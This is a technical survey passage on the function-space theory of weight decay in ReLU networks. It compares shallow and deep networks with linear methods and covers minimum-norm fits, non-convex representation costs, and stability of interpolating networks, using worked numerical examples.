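A linear method predicts with a weighted sum of the labels, where the weights depend on the inputs but not the labels. Kernel ridge regression is linear, and so is lazy training with squared loss from a network whose output starts at zero, even if training stops early. Parhi and Nowak prove that no linear method can guarantee a faster rate than N^(−3/(d+3)) for the same targets. The table shows how much more data it takes to halve the squared error at each rate, ignoring logarithmic factors.

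| Number of inputs | Weight decay on both layers | Best possible linear method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 times | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 2.6 times | 3.2 times |
| 10 | 3.4 times | 20 times |
| 100 | 3.9 times | 20 billion times |

A linear method averages the labels with weights that don't depend on the labels. It therefore cannot average over long distances along a ridge and short distances across it, because the ridge's direction can be learned only from the labels. A network trained with weight decay can turn its creases to match that direction, which lazy training cannot do because its creases hardly move.

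With one input there are no directions to find, but a target can still be rough in one place and smooth in another. Parhi and Nowak fitted such a target with a cubic smoothing spline, which uses a single penalty to control the amount of smoothing. A strong penalty flattened the rough part, and a weak one fitted noise in the smooth part. The network followed both parts. Wavelet shrinkage, a standard nonlinear technique, can do this too, and it also attains the rate N^(−4/5).

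They repeated the comparison with two inputs and a thin-plate spline, another linear method. The network and the spline both recovered a sum of three smooth bumps well, but only the network recovered a triangular wave in a random direction. They chose each λ by hand, so the experiments illustrate the theorem but do not measure the gap.

Li, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Shallow ReLU^s Networks in L^p-Type and Sobolev Spaces*, extend the upper bound to a penalty on the path norm, here the sum of each unit's absolute output weight times the total size of its hidden weights and bias. The noise need not be Gaussian, but its tails must be no heavier than a Gaussian's. They obtain the same rate, up to a logarithmic factor, for every width of at least order N^(d/(2d+3)), the number of units in the balance above. Like Parhi and Nowak's bound, theirs applies only to global minimisers of the objective.

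Li and colleagues also cover targets whose representation cost may be infinite. If the target has α bounded derivatives, where α is a whole number below (d + 3)/2, the squared error falls as N^(−2α/(2α+d)), again up to a logarithmic factor. No method can guarantee a faster rate for all such targets. For a Lipschitz target (α = 1) with ten inputs (d = 10), halving the squared error takes about 64 times as much data, even with the best choice of λ.

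## Networks with more than one hidden layer

A deeper network passes the outputs of one hidden layer to another before it forms the final weighted sum. Rescaling a unit still leaves the function unchanged, but it no longer turns weight decay into a sum of absolute values with one term per hidden unit. The extra layers replace the absolute value with a power smaller than one, and units in later layers share the outputs of earlier units.

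Let L be the number of weight layers, so a network with one hidden layer has L = 2. The penalty is now 1/L times the sum of all squared weights, which equals the earlier parameter norm when L = 2. All biases are free, and there is no free affine term.

### The exponent 2/L

In a chain with one unit per layer and weights w₁, …, w_L whose product has size p, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives

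(w₁² + … + w_L²)/L ≥ p^(2/L).

With one hidden layer, a single bend of size 8 costs 8. With two hidden layers, it costs 8^(2/3) = 4.

Sharing a second-layer unit between bends lowers the cost further. The function max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1) costs 2 with one hidden layer. It also costs 2 with two hidden layers if each bend has its own chain of units. But both first-layer units can instead feed the same second-layer unit, which leaves their sum unchanged because it is never negative. The two bends then share one output weight, and the best choice of weights costs 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. This is the lowest possible cost with two hidden layers, because Ongie and Parhi show that a function's steepest slope is at most its cost raised to the power L/2, and here the steepest slope is 2.

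A second-layer unit can also add its own kinks. The ramp 1 − max(0, 1 − max(0, x)) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays level. It has two kinks but needs only one unit per layer, so its weight penalty is 1, compared with 2 for a network with one hidden layer.

### A different fit to the example dataset

These savings can change which fit has minimum norm. With two hidden layers, the function

1 − max(0, 1.5 − |x + 0.5|)

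passes through all five points of the example dataset. It uses two first-layer units for the absolute value and one second-layer unit, and costs 2^(2/3). Its total curvature is 4, so it is not a minimum-norm fit for one hidden layer, where the lowest cost is 3.

An argument adapted from *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* shows that no exact fit with two hidden layers has a smaller weight-decay penalty. Let J be the total amount a function's slope changes, including the change from 0 to its slope at the far left and from its slope at the far right back to 0. A straight line of slope w has J = 2|w|. Applying a ReLU never raises J, because it flattens the stretches where the function is negative, and on any such stretch between two zeros the slope already had to go from negative to positive. J is therefore at most twice the path norm, which is the sum, over all routes from input to output, of the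 absolute product of the weights along the route. The path norm is at most the penalty raised to the power L/2, so the penalty is at least (J/2)^(2/L).

For the example dataset, the slope of any exact fit has to go from 0 to −1, then to 0, then to 1, and back to 0. J is therefore at least 4, and the cost with two hidden layers is at least 2^(2/3).

At x = −3, this fit predicts 1, while every minimum-norm fit with one hidden layer predicts 2. The function min(1, max(0, x) + max(0, −x − 1)) has the same cost, so it is also a minimum-norm fit. The two differ between −1 and 0, where the first dips to −0.5 and the second stays at 0. Both are still minimum-norm fits when more layers are added, because each then has a cost of 2^(2/L), which is still the lower bound.

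Hanin's procedure has no general counterpart for deeper networks, even with one input. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models* (Parkinson, Ongie and Willett, 2023) lists exact solutions from earlier work, but these cover special cases, such as inputs that are all multiples of one vector, orthonormal inputs, and networks with four layers and one input.

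### A cost that is not convex

With two hidden layers, halving a function reduces the minimum sum of squared weights needed to represent it to 63% of its original value. This minimum is not convex, because the halved function is the average of the original and the zero function, which needs no weights, and convexity would require the minimum to fall to 50% or less.

Ongie and Parhi prove a stronger result for L > 2 and networks with at least two inputs and two outputs: two functions can each have a cost of 1 while their average has a cost above 1. For example, (max(0, x₁), 0) and (0, max(0, x₂)) both have a cost of 1, and their average has a cost of 1 with one hidden layer but 1.26 with two. Averages of minimum-norm fits therefore need not be minimum-norm fits. Raising the cost to the power L/2 makes it proportional to the size of the function, but the result is still not a norm.

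The functions with finite cost form a quasi-Banach space. In such a space, the size of a sum can exceed the sum of the sizes, but only by a bounded factor, here at most 2^(L/2 − 1). In June 2026, Ongie and Parhi left open whether some true norm agrees with this measure of size up to constant factors.

Their theory covers standard fully connected networks with ordinary weight decay. They prove that N² units in each hidden layer are enough to reach the lowest possible objective on N data points, and that every global minimum at this width is also a global minimum for unlimited width. For the five points of the example dataset, 25 units per hidden layer are therefore enough, although the fit above uses only two units in the first hidden layer and one in the second. The theorem does not express the weight-decay penalty in terms of the function's derivatives, so it does not show what the optimal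 functions look like.

Very deep networks are no easier to describe. Ongie and Parhi cite a result by Jacot that bounds the representation cost of a piecewise-linear function between two kinds of rank as the number of layers L grows. Both ranks roughly count how many numbers the network must pass from input to output. They equal 1 for any nonconstant function with a single output, so the cost approaches 1 regardless of the function's shape. The limit can therefore distinguish between nonconstant functions only if they have several outputs.

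### Building a deep network from shallow ones

*Compositional Function Spaces for Deep Learning* (Parhi and Nowak, 2026, revised from a 2022 paper) applies the one-hidden-layer theory to deeper networks by changing their architecture. It places a linear layer between consecutive ReLU layers and adds skip connections, so the network becomes a chain of blocks, each a network with one hidden layer and usually several outputs. The penalty is the sum of the blocks' Radon-domain penalties.

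In a block with several outputs, each hidden unit has a vector v of output weights and contributes ‖v‖‖w‖. This favors solutions in which outputs share units. If four outputs all equal max(0, x), one shared unit contributes 2, while four separate units contribute a total of 4.

The rescaling argument applies within each block, so weight decay on this architecture is equivalent to the sum of the block penalties. Weight decay on an ordinary deep network is a different penalty, because that network has a single weight matrix where this architecture has two.

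The theorem about width follows from the one for shallow networks. In an optimal chain, each block must be a minimum-norm fit to its own outputs at the N data points, so we can replace it with a finite block that has the same outputs at those points and no larger norm. A block with d outputs needs at most N² or Nd hidden units, whichever is smaller. The one-hidden-layer results therefore describe each block, but only once the blocks' outputs at the data points are known, and the theorem does not determine them.

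### A true norm, and why it differs from weight decay

*Deep Neural Variation Spaces* keeps the ordinary architecture but changes the penalty. The construction starts with the affine functions whose weights and bias lie within fixed bounds. It applies a ReLU to each, then forms all weighted sums of the results whose absolute weights add up to at most 1, together with the limits of these sums. Repeating this step for each further layer gives the functions of norm at most 1. The norm of any other function is the smallest factor by which we have to enlarge this set to include it.

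For ReLU networks, this norm corresponds to the path norm, except in how it treats the first layer. A small weight-decay penalty guarantees a small norm, but the function with the smaller penalty can have the larger norm. Doubling every weight in a network with L layers of weights and no biases multiplies its output and path norm by 2^L, but its weight-decay penalty by only 4.

The difference is large for functions that oscillate. Let T be the tent that rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = ½, falls back to 0 at x = 1, and is zero elsewhere. Applying T ten times in succession gives a function with 512 teeth and slopes of 1,024 and −1,024. The weight-decay penalty for this function is its total curvature, about 2.1 million, with one hidden layer, but at most 44 with ten hidden layers of three units each. Its path norm is at least about 1 million at any depth.

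This is an example of a general result. For functions of one input on the interval from −1 to 1, *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* shows that the deep norm is at least half the one-hidden-layer norm and at most equal to it. In this sense depth adds almost nothing, but the result does not apply to weight decay. With several inputs, a function of deep norm at most 1 still cannot oscillate rapidly along any line, but depth does add new functions, such as the pyramid, whose one-hidden-layer norm is infinite. As of July 2026, it was unknown whether a third hidden layer adds any more.

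The three theories compare as follows for N data points:

| Theory | Penalty on the parameters | Ordinary weight decay? | Sufficient number of ReLU units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parhi and Nowak | Sum of ‖v‖‖w‖ over all units in all blocks | Only with added linear layers and skip connections | The smaller of N² and Nd in a block with d outputs |
| Ongie and Parhi | Sum of squared weights | Yes | N² in every hidden layer |
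| *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* | Path norm | No | N^(L − ℓ) in hidden layer ℓ |

### Added linear layers favour few directions

Parkinson and colleagues isolate one effect of depth by adding linear layers before the only ReLU layer. The network can still represent exactly the same functions, because the product of several weight matrices is another matrix. The added layers change only how large the weights must be to represent each function.

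The rows of W are the hidden weight vectors. Its singular values measure how much weight lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. With L layers of weights, weight decay penalises the sum of the singular values, each raised to the power 2/(L − 1). Two perpendicular hidden weight vectors of length 1 give singular values 1 and 1, while two identical ones give √2 and 0. Without added layers, the penalty on W is 2 for both pairs. With one added layer, it is 2 for the perpendicular pair and 1.41 for the identical pair, and with three added layers it is 2 and 1.19. Weight decay therefore favours aligned hidden weight vectors once layers are added.

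This changes the minimum-norm fits for the earlier dataset in the plane, which has label 1 at the origin and 0 at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). With one hidden layer, those fits were the two single folds along the diagonals and all their weighted averages. If we add one linear layer, a single fold has norm 2, the lowest possible, but the even mixture of both folds has norm 2.52. Only the two single folds remain optimal. At the input (1, 1), a minimum-norm fit now predicts either −1 or 1, whereas before it could also predict any value in between.

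Parkinson and colleagues prove a general version of this effect. They measure how strongly a function varies in different directions by averaging the products of its partial derivatives over the inputs. The more linear layers the network has, the fewer directions a minimum-norm fit can vary in substantially, even if the data do not come from a function that varies in only a few directions. As the number of linear layers grows, a function's weight penalty approaches the number of directions in which it varies. For the parity labels with 100 inputs, the penalty therefore approaches 1 for the zigzag along the diagonal and 100 for the averaged network, which had the smaller penalty with one hidden layer.

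The theorems concern global minimisers, but the effect also appeared in networks trained by standard methods. When the labels depended on only a few directions in the input space, adding a moderate number of linear layers helped the network find those directions and improved its predictions, including on inputs from a different distribution.

### Replacing one training point

In *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026) study how much a prediction changes when one training example is replaced by another from the same distribution. A method is stable if this change is usually small, and under mild assumptions a stable method predicts about as well on new data as on the training data. They consider networks without biases that fit labels of 1 and −1 exactly with minimum norm. They assume that gradient flow finds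 such networks, but the theorem of Lyu and Li that they cite guarantees only a stationary point.

The main result assumes that the early layers are already stable and that the next weight matrix has nearly rank one. A rank-one matrix outputs a fixed vector multiplied by a single number that depends on the input. Because the network has no biases, the remaining layers can only multiply this number by one constant if it is positive and by another if it is negative. Minimizing the norm of the weights also keeps the number away from zero at the training points, since the later layers would otherwise need large weights to output 1 or −1. The labels then nearly determine the two constants, so replacing one training example cannot change the constants much.

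The guarantee can be weak. Suppose some network fits the data with the squared weights in each layer adding up to at most 4. For a network with five layers of weights whose third matrix has rank one, the bound allows the prediction to change about 2,000 times as much as the output of the early layers. El Harzli and colleagues also assume both conditions without proving that minimum-norm networks satisfy them.

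They give a counterexample to show that stable early layers are not enough. A network with two hidden layers fits the points (½, 0) and (0, 1/10), with labels 1 and −1. Moving the first point to (¼, 0) while keeping its label changes the prediction at (½, 0) from 1 to 2. The part of the early layers that they track does not change, because it depends only on the second coordinate. But in any ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so every exact fit to the new data must predict 2 at (½, 0), whatever its depth or norm.
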